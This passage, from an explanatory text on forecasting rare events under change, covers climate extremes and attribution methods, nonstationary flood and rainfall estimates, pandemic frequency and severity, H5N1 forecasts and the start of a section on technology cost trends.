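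Local data were noisy, so both groups took the date of the change from a larger record. Livezey and colleagues took 1975 from global temperatures, and those who argued for higher hurricane rates took 1995 from activity across the whole Atlantic. Borrowing a date works only if the local series follows the larger one. Most US regions were warming along with the globe, at least in winter, and global warming had a known cause that was still getting stronger. Hurricane landfalls followed Atlantic activity only loosely, and nobody could say with confidence what had caused the active period or when it would end.

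## Tying the rate to a cause: heatwaves, heavy rain and floods

Windows and discounting weight a past year by its age. A forecaster who knows what is changing the rate can instead model how the rate depends on a covariate, a measured quantity such as global temperature, and estimate the rate at the covariate's current value. Data from 1950 remain useful because they show what happened at that year's temperature. As in the earlier example of accidents on icy days, only the relation between the covariate and the rate has to stay constant.

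### How a small shift multiplies extremes

Suppose a town's average summer temperature follows a normal distribution. One summer in 100 is then more than 2.33 standard deviations hotter than the mean. If the mean rises by one standard deviation and the spread stays the same, that same temperature is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and about one summer in 11 exceeds it.

| Chance before warming | After warming of 0.5 standard deviations | After warming of 1 standard deviation |
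|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4.6 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 29 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 55 |

The same warming makes the 1-in-10 summer about four times as likely and the 1-in-1,000 summer about 18 times as likely. A forecaster who counted only very hot summers would need decades to notice either change. The covariate model reveals the changes sooner because it uses every summer, hot or cool, to estimate how far the mean has moved.

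The multiple also depends on how the forecaster defines the event. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, point out that averaging over a large area removes local noise, which makes the effect of warming look larger. If averaging halved the standard deviation in the example, the same warming would equal two standard deviations, and the 1-in-100 summer would become a 1-in-2.7 summer.

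### A distribution for yearly maximums

Normal distributions often describe the tails of weather data badly. For the hottest or wettest day of the year, researchers usually use the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. The highest of many similar, independent values tends towards this distribution, much as their average tends towards a normal one. It has three parameters:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

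The location μ (mu) shifts the distribution up or down, the scale σ (sigma) sets its spread, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly the upper tail thins out. If ξ is negative, as it usually is for heat, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive, there is no upper limit.

For heat, the usual covariate model lets the location shift with global temperature T and keeps the other two parameters constant:

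μ = μ₀ + αT

The forecaster estimates μ₀, α, σ and ξ from the whole record. They then enter today's T, calculate the chance p of exceeding the temperature of interest, and get the return period, 1/p. Entering a lower or higher T gives the return period in a past or future climate.

Rainfall cannot be negative, so for heavy rain Philip and colleagues scale the distribution instead of shifting it. Every amount rises by the same percentage, and the ratio σ/μ stays constant. The physical reason is that warmer air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree Celsius. Suppose σ is a quarter of μ and ξ is 0.1. If all amounts rise by 7%, the return period of the old 100-year rainfall falls to 66 years, and after three such rises it falls to 30 years. This is a large change for storm drain design, but warming often shortens the return periods of extreme heat much more.

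### From an event to a probability ratio

World Weather Attribution, a group that studies the role of climate change in extreme weather, made its first analysis during a heatwave in Paris in 2015. According to World Weather Attribution's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, its main lesson since then is that attribution itself is only one step out of eight. The protocol sets out all of them:

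1. **Trigger.** The researchers choose an event by the severity of its impacts, such as the number of deaths, and check that there are enough observations and that climate models can represent it.
2. **Definition.** They reduce the event to one number, such as the highest daily temperature of the year averaged over a region. The threshold is the value that the event reached.
3. **Observed trend.** They fit a distribution that depends on global temperature and estimate the event's return period in today's climate. Ideally they would have 150 years of consistent observations, but they rarely do.
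4. **Model evaluation.** They discard climate models that fail to reproduce features of the observed weather, such as its seasonal cycle and the spread of its extremes.
5. **Attribution.** They calculate p₁, the chance of an event at least this extreme today, and p₀, the chance in a climate without human emissions. The probability ratio is p₁/p₀. Since a climate model may run too hot or too cold, they look in each model for an event with the same return period, not the same temperature.
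6. **Synthesis.** They combine the observations and the models, and widen the uncertainty if the models disagree by more than chance would explain.
7. **Vulnerability and exposure.** They examine who was at risk, because the same weather can do very different damage. Excess deaths from heat more than halved in Paris and Barcelona after heat plans followed the 2003 heatwave.
8. **Communication.** They publish a statement of the result.

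The forecaster mainly needs p₁, the current base rate, although public attention goes to the probability ratio. An event that has become 100 times more likely may still be rare, with a return period of 10,000 years.

The method uses the many moderate extremes in the record to estimate the chance of a severe one. This works only if both follow the same distribution. Dividing the record into periods and counting how often the threshold is exceeded in each avoids that assumption, but Philip and colleagues note that the result is usually very uncertain.

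The forecaster also needs the right covariate. In India, air pollution and irrigation have affected extreme heat as much as global warming has. In Europe, the roughness of the land surface appears to affect winter storms much more than climate change does. Fitting such extremes against global temperature would still produce a slope, because many things have changed while the world warmed, but the slope would be a poor guide to the effects of further warming.

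### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern US and western Canada broke temperature records in several cities by several degrees. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia and about 300 in Washington and Oregon. The paper analyses the highest daily temperature of the year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. In 2021 this was 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C.

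A GEV fit to the earlier years alone put the upper limit below 39.7°C, even after allowing for warming, so by that estimate the heatwave was impossible. When Philip and colleagues assumed the heatwave came from the same distribution as the earlier ones, they estimated a return period of about 1,000 years.

An invented example shows how one observation can make so much difference. Suppose that the location in today's climate is 31°C and the scale is 1.5°C, and compare three values of the shape:

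| Shape ξ | 10-year temperature | 100-year temperature | Upper limit | Return period of 39.7°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 33.6°C | 35.1°C | 37°C | Infinite |
| −0.15 | 33.9°C | 36.0°C | 41°C | About 800,000 years |
| −0.05 | 34.2°C | 37.2°C | 61°C | About 940 years |

The three distributions differ by only 0.6°C at the 10-year level, so ordinary summers barely help tell them apart. With 70 years of data, the standard error of ξ is close to 0.1, the gap between neighbouring rows. A single extreme value can therefore determine whether such an event is impossible or just rare under the fitted model.

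Philip and colleagues call their 1,000-year figure a first-order estimate. They say the heatwave may have been very bad luck, or feedbacks may have amplified the heat in a way that a steady shift with global temperature does not capture. They assume it was bad luck but say the possible role of feedbacks needs more research. If feedbacks were responsible and become stronger as the world warms, 1,000 years is too long, and extending the past relation with global temperature will understate future heatwaves too.

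Combining the observations with climate models, they found that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, and that it was about 2°C hotter than a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave would have been in 1850–1900. The temperature difference is probably more reliable than the return period or the probability ratio, which depend heavily on the shape of the far tail. In the shifting GEV model, every return level rises by the same amount, αT, so the temperature difference depends mainly on the trend, which is estimated from all the years of data.

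The fit also predicts that with another 0.8°C of global warming, a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave in the region would be about one degree hotter again.

### Starting the analysis because something happened

Researchers analysed the Pacific Northwest in July 2021 because June had been so hot. Starting a study because an event has just happened biases the estimate of its rate, even if the climate is not changing. Suppose an event has a 1% chance each year, and researchers begin a study as soon as it first happens. If it first happens in year N, a simple count gives a rate of 1/N. This estimate averages 4.7%, almost five times the true rate, because half of the studies begin within 69 years. Leaving out the event that prompted the study gives a rate of zero, which is also wrong.

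Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2020), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, propose a fit that accounts for the study having been prompted by an extreme event. It assumes that the earlier years had to fall below the level that triggers a study and that the last year had to exceed it. The fit then learns nothing from the last year being extreme, but still uses the amount by which it exceeded the trigger. They applied the method to the River Lune in England, which in 2015 had the largest flow ever measured in the UK. Ignoring the timing of the study would have led engineers to build defences substantially larger than necessary.

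Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, tested such corrections in simulations. Accounting for the timing substantially reduced the error in the estimated 200-year level. They also examined the bias from choosing the place. If researchers watch 100 independent regions, a 1-in-1,000-year event will occur in one of them about once a decade. The return period for that region can be correct, and a resident may need it for planning, but the event is not surprising on a global scale.

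The definition of the event can add to the problem. The protocol warns that choosing the area and duration that make the weather look most extreme produces a very long return period. In the 2021 study, Philip and colleagues drew the boundaries around the places where most people felt the heat, rather than around the most unusual temperatures. This limits the bias, though they still chose the region after the event.

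The collection of studies as a whole is also biased. Researchers have fewer opportunities to study events that are becoming rarer, so, according to the protocol, even an objective trigger tilts the collection towards extremes that are becoming more common. The share of published studies that find an increase is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all extremes that are increasing.

### Why the speed of warming matters for records

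In *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes*, Fischer, Sippel and Knutti (2021) used climate models to show that the probability of heat breaking the old record by a wide margin depends on how fast the world is warming, not on how warm it already is. In high-emission scenarios, week-long heat extremes that beat the record by at least three standard deviations were two to seven times as likely in 2021–2050 as in 1991–2020, and three to 21 times as likely in 2051–2080.

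In an unchanging climate, the chance that year n sets a record is 1/n. Warming makes records more likely because each new year competes with years from a cooler climate. The GEV distribution with ξ = 0 gives a simple formula. If the location rises by c each year and the required margin is m, both measured in units of the scale σ, the yearly chance in a long record is

1 / (1 + e^m / (e^c − 1))

For a margin of three, this gives:

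| Climate | Chance of breaking the record by at least 3σ |
|---|---|
| No warming, in the 100th year of the record | 1 in 1,990 |
| Warming of 0.25σ per decade | 1 in 790 |
| Warming of 0.5σ per decade | 1 in 390 |
| 30 years after warming of 0.5σ per decade stops | 1 in 1,020 |

In the last two rows, the final year of warming and a year three decades later have equally warm climates, so a fixed temperature is just as easy to exceed in both. But large jumps in the record become rarer once warming stops, because each new year has to beat a growing number of earlier years that had the same climate.

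Under steady warming, this calculation also connects the covariate model to discounting with δ = e^(−c), because a year from k years ago affects the chance of a new record e^(−ck) times as much as a year in the current climate would. At 0.5σ per decade, δ is about 0.95, so even a century of observations lowers that chance little more than 20 years from the current climate would.

People who prepare for the worst event they remember are therefore most exposed while the climate is changing quickly. The old record was set in a climate that no longer exists, and the next record may exceed it by a wide margin.

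### Is stationarity dead?

Engineers have traditionally designed dams, drains and flood defences as if rivers varied within fixed limits. In *Stationarity Is Dead*, Milly and colleagues (2008) argued that water managers should stop assuming this by default, because human-caused climate change was altering average and extreme rainfall, evaporation and river flows. Past records therefore no longer showed the range of future conditions.

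The hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis objected that the argument confused change with nonstationarity. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015), he and Alberto Montanari argue that stationarity is a property of models, not of rivers. A stationary model can produce decades of high flows followed by decades of low ones if it includes long-term persistence, the tendency of wet years to follow wet years. To justify a nonstationary model, a forecaster needs a known rule for how the probabilities change that will also hold in the future.

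Persistence makes a record much less informative than the same number of independent years. Hydrologists measure persistence with the Hurst coefficient, H, which is 0.5 when years are independent and closer to 1 when persistence is strong. The variance of an n-year average is proportional to n^(2H − 2). With H = 0.8, a century of data estimates the long-run average only as precisely as about six independent years would. A rise over 50 years may then be ordinary variation, and a test that assumes independent years will find far too many trends.

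Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argue in *Stationarity is undead* that nonstationary models give more uncertain estimates of rare floods because they have more parameters, and that this uncertainty can be larger than the change the models are meant to capture. They would keep the stationary model unless the change has a well-understood physical cause and there is some way to predict how it will continue.

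Milly and colleagues have the better argument about the default when warming affects the quantity directly. Physics gives us reason to expect more extreme heat as the climate warms, and forecasters can project global temperature and use it as a covariate. The critics' demand for a specific mechanism is harder to meet for floods, which depend on soil, snow, dams and paving as well as rain. According to the protocol, rain in central Europe in 2013 caused worse floods than some heavier storms had, because it fell in early summer on saturated soil and melting snow. A trend in heavy rain therefore need not produce the same trend in floods.

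### Testing flood models on later years

Luke and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches out of sample in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*. They took 1,250 records of the largest yearly flow in US rivers, fitted models to the first half of each record and tested them on the second half. The candidates were:

- a stationary model, which ignores any trend in the first half
- a trend model, which extends the trend through the second half
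- an updated stationary model, which uses the trend to estimate conditions at the end of the first half and then holds them constant

The plain stationary model predicted best overall, and extending the trend was rarely best. Where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half, the updated stationary model was strongly preferable to both the plain model and the extended trend. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such basins.

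The trade-off between bias and random error helps to explain this result. Suppose a forecaster uses 50 years of data to predict the average level of the next 50. The years are independent, and any trend continues at the same pace. The typical misses, in standard deviations of the yearly noise, are:

| True trend per decade | Stationary | Updated stationary | Extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
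| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The updated model is best when the trend is between about 0.06 and 0.17 standard deviations per decade. Ignoring the trend works better when it is weaker than that, and extending the trend works better when it is stronger. Many US winter temperatures were rising by at least 0.5 standard deviations per decade, which is one reason trend methods did much better for temperature normals than for floods.

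The comparison also assumes that the trend continues. If a trend of 0.2 per decade stops after the first 50 years, the typical misses become 0.51 for the stationary model, 0.28 for the updated one and 0.72 for the extended trend. A river's flood rate may settle at a new level like this once a town has finished paving its fields or a dam has filled. The forecaster then needs a model that includes the change so far without predicting more of it.

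A covariate that measures the cause, such as the paved share of the basin, would be better than the date, because the forecast would stop rising when the paving stopped. But the forecaster would still have to estimate the covariate's effect from the same noisy flood record, so the estimate would still have random error.

### NOAA Atlas 15

Engineers in the United States take their design rainfall from Atlas 14, a set of estimates that NOAA has published region by region since 2004. They look up, for example, how much rain falls in the heaviest six hours of a 100-year storm. Atlas 14 assumes that the probability of a given amount of rain does not change over time. Its replacement, Atlas 15, will cover the whole country and allow for such change.

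The assumption matters because drains and bridges last for decades. If the yearly chance of a storm that overwhelms a drain stays at 1%, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39%. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 2% over the same period, the 50-year chance is 53%.

NOAA plans to divide the work into two volumes, much as the flood tests suggest. In Volume 1, it will estimate today's rainfall probabilities from historical observations, accounting for past trends. In Volume 2, it will adjust those estimates for future warming, using climate models instead of extending the local trend. NOAA's form for public reviewers lists warming levels from 1.5°C to 5°C, so an engineer could choose a level without having to predict when it will be reached.

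Estimates of extremes in both volumes are unavoidably sensitive to a few large values. While updating Atlas 14 for the East Coast, NOAA staff found that someone had entered 1.10 inches instead of 11.10 for the rain from Hurricane Floyd in 1999 at a station in Murfreesboro, North Carolina. The *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) says that one missing extreme can significantly change the estimates. The staff are now searching for other storms that the archives missed.

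NOAA released a pilot of Atlas 15 for Montana in September 2024. In spring 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2, and the Daily Herald reported that work on the climate projections had been on hold for months. In a NOAA presentation, Smith (2025) said that the full release would contain only one volume, based on historical data. In August 2025, ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025) reported that funding was back, and NOAA's public description of the project again included both volumes.

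NOAA had also planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026, but in its May 2026 progress report it expected to release them by September 2026, with public peer review to follow. Atlas 14 remains the national standard until NOAA publishes the final version of Volume 1.

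## Pandemics: few events, extreme sizes and changing exposure

Pandemic forecasters have far less data than engineers, who can learn about a 100-year storm from thousands of smaller ones. The usual list of pandemics since 1918 has five entries: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. With so few events, adding or dropping one changes the base rate considerably.

### How the definition sets the rate

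Five pandemics in the 109 years from 1918 to 2026 give a rate of 4.6% a year. Counting only pandemics that killed at least a million people removes the 2009 influenza pandemic, for which *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists estimates of 152,000 to 575,000 deaths. Raising the threshold to ten million leaves only 1918 and COVID-19.

| Definition | Events | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
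|---|---|---|---|
| All five pandemics | 5 | 4.6% | 37% |
| At least 1 million deaths | 4 | 3.7% | 31% |
| At least 10 million deaths | 2 | 1.8% | 17% |

Random error is larger still. Even if the rate has been constant, two events in 109 years give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 6.6% a year, and five events give one of 1.5% to 10.7%.

Whether COVID-19 passes the ten-million mark depends on how we count deaths. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues compare the 5.4 million deaths that countries reported for 2020 and 2021 with an estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. They think the disease directly killed 11 to 12 million people in those two years. A forecaster who uses reported deaths would count only the 1918 pandemic and get a rate of 0.9%.

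A fixed threshold also doesn't account for population growth. Estimates of deaths in the 1957 pandemic range from 0.7 to 1.5 million, so that pandemic might fall below the one-million threshold. The same share of the 2020 population would be 1.9 to 4.0 million people.

HIV is missing from the list, although Cirillo and Taleb put its death toll at about 30 million. Including it raises the rate of ten-million-death events from 1.8% to 2.8%. A hospital planner may have good reason to leave it out, because its deaths came over decades rather than in a sudden wave. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know how often a new pathogen kills tens of millions of people. Cirillo and Taleb start the HIV pandemic in 1920, but doctors recognised AIDS only in 1981, so whether a count beginning in 1950 includes it depends on which date is used.

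The 1977 influenza killed relatively few people and may have escaped from a Russian laboratory working on a 1940s strain, according to Astral Codex Ten's *H5N1*. Adding it to the five raises the broad rate to 5.5%, and adding HIV as well raises it to 6.4%. But a laboratory escape is weak evidence of how often viruses jump from animals to people, so a forecaster of natural pandemics should probably exclude 1977. A forecaster of all pandemics should keep it and ask whether laboratory work has become riskier since.

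Counting near misses provides more data. Asterisk's *What Comes After COVID* includes dangerous new pathogens that had limited spread between people and then died out. These cases show which kinds of microbe might cause the next pandemic, but they are also the events earlier generations were most likely to overlook.

The start date also affects the estimated rate. Counts often begin in 1918 because the deadliest influenza pandemic on record happened then, which biases the rate upwards. Starting in 1919 halves the rate of pandemics that kill at least ten million people, from 1.8% to 0.9% a year.

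### Four centuries of epidemics

Because pandemics are rare, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) also included smaller epidemics in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They assembled data on 476 epidemics since 1600 and modeled the number of epidemics per year separately from their intensity. For rare extremes, the yearly chance of an epidemic at or above a given intensity is roughly the number of epidemics per year multiplied by the share that reach that intensity.

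They define intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. To estimate its distribution, they used only the 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, since vaccines and effective treatments cut many later ones short. They had death tolls for 182 of these. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and they knew only the timing and duration of the remaining 105. They also left out epidemics still under way, including HIV and COVID-19.

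With intensity i in deaths per thousand people per year, the fitted share of epidemics above i (for i of at least 0.001) is

0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−0.71)

The 1918 pandemic had an intensity of 5.7, and by the formula about one epidemic in 285 is at least that intense. Marani and colleagues found that this distribution fitted the whole period, so they held it constant and let only the number of epidemics vary, in 20-year blocks. The yearly chance of an epidemic at least that intense was 1.1% around 1918 and 0.25% for 2000 to 2019, a return period of 400 years. The difference comes entirely from the number of epidemics, which fell from about three a year to about 0.7, judging by these figures. A conventional model with a constant rate gave a return period of 235 years for the whole period.

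The table applies the 2000–2019 rate to three events. The last column shows the results if new diseases emerge three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades.

| Event | Intensity | Return period | Chance in 100 years | Chance if emergence triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% | 99% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% | 76% |
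| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% | 55% |

The 38% became the best-known result, usually quoted as the lifetime chance of another COVID-19. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* applies it to an event with a 2% chance each year, and the paper's own summary also applies it to pandemics "similar to COVID-19". But the 38% was calculated for an event eight times as intense as COVID-19, a factor taken from models of what would have happened in some countries without lockdowns and other controls.

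That row is arguably the better comparison, though. The intensity distribution describes epidemics that ran their course without modern medicine, whereas COVID-19's actual toll reflects lockdowns and vaccines. For estimating how often a pathogen as dangerous as the COVID-19 virus appears, the uncontrolled toll is the relevant one, and it gives about 0.5% a year instead of 1.7%.

The published margins of error are too narrow. Marani and colleagues give 55 to 64 years for the 59-year figure, but they obtained such ranges by varying the recorded intensities by up to 50%. This ignores chance variation in the number of epidemics, which was perhaps 14 in 20 years. One standard error on a count of 14 is alone enough to widen the range to 46 to 81 years.

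The projected tripling is also hard to reconcile with their own data, in which epidemics became less frequent after 1918. Poor early records cannot explain that fall, since missing epidemics would make the early rate look too low. The tripling comes from separate research on how often new diseases emerge.

### Death tolls without a stable average

Cirillo and Taleb studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, starting with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and the three largest events for 73%.

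They found that the tail follows a power law, in which the chance of a toll above x falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). They estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. At that value, a toll ten times as large is only about four times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected toll than the step below it. If tolls had no upper limit, the average would be infinite, as it would be for any ξ of 1 or more.

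No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fit the tail on that scale, and convert the result back. This raises the average from 4.9 million to 7 million. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 when they changed every death toll at random by up to 20% or dropped up to seven events.

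*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, explains the same data equally well. Corral simulated 72 epidemics from it and reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. A power law is adequate for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal is significantly better when smaller ones are included.

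The choice of distribution matters less to a planner than it might seem. Corral's fitted log-normal has an average of about 25 million deaths, or 14 million if we cap each toll at the world's population, both well above the sample average of 4.9 million. Under either distribution, a few dozen events will usually miss the largest tolls that could occur, so the historical average is probably too low.

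The reference class is a bigger worry, because the Black Death and the plague of Justinian make up 57% of the deaths in the dataset, and antibiotics can now treat plague. If we dropped every disease that medicine has brought under control, the 1918 influenza and HIV would remain in the tail, but we would have much less evidence about its shape.

A heavy tail also explains why a single pandemic can greatly raise the expected toll while barely changing the estimated frequency. Each pandemic adds one to the count, whatever its size. The five since 1918 killed about 77 million people, using excess deaths for COVID-19, or 0.7 million a year. Suppose a pandemic in 2027 killed the same share of people as the 1918 pandemic, which would be 194 million at the 2020 population. The estimated rate of pandemics would rise from 4.6% to 5.5% a year, and the average toll from 0.7 million to 2.5 million deaths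 a year. The forecaster should then raise the chance of another pandemic only slightly, but greatly raise the amount worth spending on preparation.

### Simulated outbreaks

Madhav and colleagues simulate outbreaks instead of relying only on recorded ones. For each outbreak, their program randomly selects where the virus first infects a person, how easily it spreads, how deadly it is, and when controls and vaccines arrive. It then tracks the virus's spread through a model of the world's population and travel. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times for influenza and coronaviruses.

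The simulated average was 2.5 million deaths a year, more than three times the historical average. Events that killed over 50 million people made up 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks and caused 68% of the deaths. About half the outbreaks averaged 120 deaths.

Their main result is that a pandemic with a toll like COVID-19's has a 2–3% chance of occurring each year, which means such pandemics are expected more often than once a century. This estimate uses reported deaths, which had reached 6.5 million by the end of 2022. Most of their other results count all direct deaths, and by that measure the chance of at least ten million deaths is 4.2% a year.

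| Method | What counts as COVID-sized | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count since 1918 | At least 10 million deaths | 1.8% |
| Marani and colleagues | COVID-19's actual intensity | 1.7% |
| Marani and colleagues | Eight times that intensity | 0.5% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 6.5 million reported deaths | 2–3% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 10 million direct deaths | 4.2% |

The history since 1918 does not rule out the highest of these, 4.2% a year, because at that rate there would be a 17% chance of two or fewer such pandemics in 109 years.

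The gap between reported and direct deaths becomes very large for the most extreme pandemics. In the simulations, a repeat of 1918 has less than a 0.001% chance a year when measured by reported deaths, but 100 million direct deaths have a 0.6% chance. Historians try to include unreported deaths in their estimates for 1918, so the direct figure seems the fairer comparison.

Simulation can represent modern travel and vaccines, which old records cannot, but it still takes its inputs from history, including the time between influenza pandemics. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals cover only random variation in the simulated sample. Their model also leaves out HIV-like diseases, laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and pathogens unknown to science, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound.

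### Are new diseases emerging more often?

More people live close to animals and to each other than in 1918, and they travel much faster. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten people, six of whom then took international flights. These changes are good causal reasons to expect more outbreaks, but scientists have also become much better at detecting them.

Researchers who counted 335 infectious diseases that emerged between 1940 and 2004 tried to correct for how hard scientists were looking, which they measured by the number of articles in a leading journal of infectious disease. They still found an increase in new diseases over time, but the correction is imperfect because new diseases themselves lead to more articles. New diseases peaked in the 1980s and then became less frequent even as reporting effort grew. The peak may partly reflect AIDS, which left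 many people vulnerable to other infections.

A later analysis of outbreaks since 1980 adjusted for national differences such as wealth, press freedom and internet use. It found that outbreaks became more numerous and involved more kinds of disease, but cases per capita fell. Prevention and treatment may have improved faster than outbreaks multiplied. Here too, the adjustment could remove too much or too little, because internet use grew alongside travel and trade, which spread disease.

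In *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events*, Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) accounted for changes in detection by leaving out the pathogens whose monitoring had changed most. They excluded influenza, diseases carried by insects, viruses that cause cases every year, and viruses with fewer than 50 recorded deaths. That left Ebola, Marburg, Nipah, Machupo and the first SARS virus, which jumped from animals to people 75 times between 1963 and 2019 and killed 17,232 people. The number of outbreaks grew by 5.0% a year and the number of deaths by 8.7%.

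If those trends continue, the same viruses will cause four times as many outbreaks in 2050 as in 2020 and 12 times as many deaths. The projection for deaths depends heavily on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, which was one of the 75 outbreaks but caused nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Without that epidemic, deaths grew by 5.1% a year, which would make them about four and a half times as high in 2050 as in 2020.

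The exclusions do not remove detection bias entirely. Scientists first identified Ebola in 1976 and Nipah in 1999, so an outbreak of either in the 1960s would probably have been recorded as an unexplained fever. The 50-death rule also selects viruses partly by the deaths they caused late in the period.

More importantly for the pandemic rate, Meadows and colleagues left out the viruses behind all five pandemics since 1918. If pandemics had become more frequent by 5% a year over those 109 years, only about 6% of them should have come in the first half of the period, but three of the five did. Excluding 1918, because the count starts there, that growth rate would give about a 2% chance of two or more of the other four coming so early. Spillovers of some viruses may well have multiplied, but pandemics have not become more frequent at anything close to 5% a year.

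A covariate would help here if anyone could find the right one. Most spillovers die out, and the share that become pandemics depends on the virus, on travel and on how quickly governments react. Someone who multiplies the pandemic rate by the growth in spillovers assumes that this share has stayed constant. Better medicine and faster vaccines could lower that share, or they could reduce the deaths in each pandemic without changing the number of pandemics.

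### H5N1 influenza, 2024 to 2026

H5N1 is a bird influenza that has infected people occasionally since 1997. In early 2024 it turned up in American dairy cattle, and by the end of the year it had reached herds in 16 states. Each infected farm worker gave the virus another chance to adapt to people, or to exchange genes with a human influenza virus.

Forecasters disagreed about what this meant for 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States would record at least 10,000 human cases, a rough stand-in for a pandemic, while the prediction market Manifold gave 40%. Astral Codex Ten sided with Metaculus because of its better track record and more careful discussion. It noted that 5% was also the historical rate, based on five influenza pandemics in about a century. Leaving 1977 out of that count would lower the rate to about 3.7%.

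Astral Codex Ten explains that the visible threat left the forecast at the historical average because that average already includes many years in which some worrying strain was circulating unseen. Monitoring identifies the strain to worry about, which shifts the risk towards H5N1 and away from the others. Adding 2.5% for all other strains brought the total to 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the base rate.

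Swift Centre's *Bird Flu* reports a panel whose average for the same threshold was 4.5%. The forecasters were close together but had taken different routes:

- One began with 0.7–1% a year for an H5N1 pandemic and went up to 4.5% because of the spread among mammals.
- Another began with 4% for any influenza pandemic and went down to 3.5% because bird influenza had never spread between people in a sustained way.
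- A third saw little reason to move from the base rate and stayed at 4%.

Their agreement therefore supports the number less than it seems to. One forecaster more than quadrupled their estimate because of the cattle outbreak, while another started from a broader reference class and had to ask whether H5N1 belonged in it.

The forecasters also expected a heavy tail. Their median forecast for deaths by the end of 2027 was about 670, but they gave a 10% chance of more than a million.

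Estimates of severity also depended on the reference class. In earlier outbreaks, about half of the people with confirmed H5N1 had died, but doctors had mostly tested the very ill. None of the first 61 recent American cases was fatal, and many of these were mild infections found by wider testing. Ordinary influenza pandemics suggested a fatality rate of 0.01–0.2%, while the 1918 pandemic suggested 2–10%. Astral Codex Ten put most of its probability on the ordinary range and 7% on something at least as bad as 1918.

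No H5N1 pandemic occurred in 2025. Metaculus resolved "No" on its questions about human-to-human transmission before 2026 and 10,000 American cases by the end of 2025. American authorities reported five more human cases in October and November 2026, three in Washington State and two in Oregon, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). One patient, who had other health conditions, died on 1 November. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes the death as the first reported one linked to infected dairy cattle. Investigators found no infections among the patients' close contacts, and WHO still rated the risk to the general public as low.

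The year without a pandemic is evidence for Metaculus's 5% over Manifold's 40%, but only by a factor of about 1.6. It provides almost no evidence about whether the panel should have started from 1% or 4%, because that outcome was at least 96% likely under both.

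## Technology trends: forecasting growth rates and counting past jumps

Forecasters have only a handful of pandemics to count, but they usually have a new price or performance figure for a technology every year. However, old figures are poor guides to the next one. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. If it had fallen smoothly at that rate, the average price over the 33 years to 2013 would be more than $6, and a forecaster who used that average for 2014 would be too high by a factor of about nine.

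The yearly percentage changes are much more alike than the prices. The forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each price and subtracts the previous year's logarithm. A fall from $20 to $18 and a fall from $1 to $0.90 both become −0.105, so 1985 can belong to the same reference class as 2013. The growth rate differs between technologies, but it may stay roughly stable within each one.

### A random walk with drift

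Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y this year = y last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from where the previous year ended. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms instead assumes that costs keep returning to the line.

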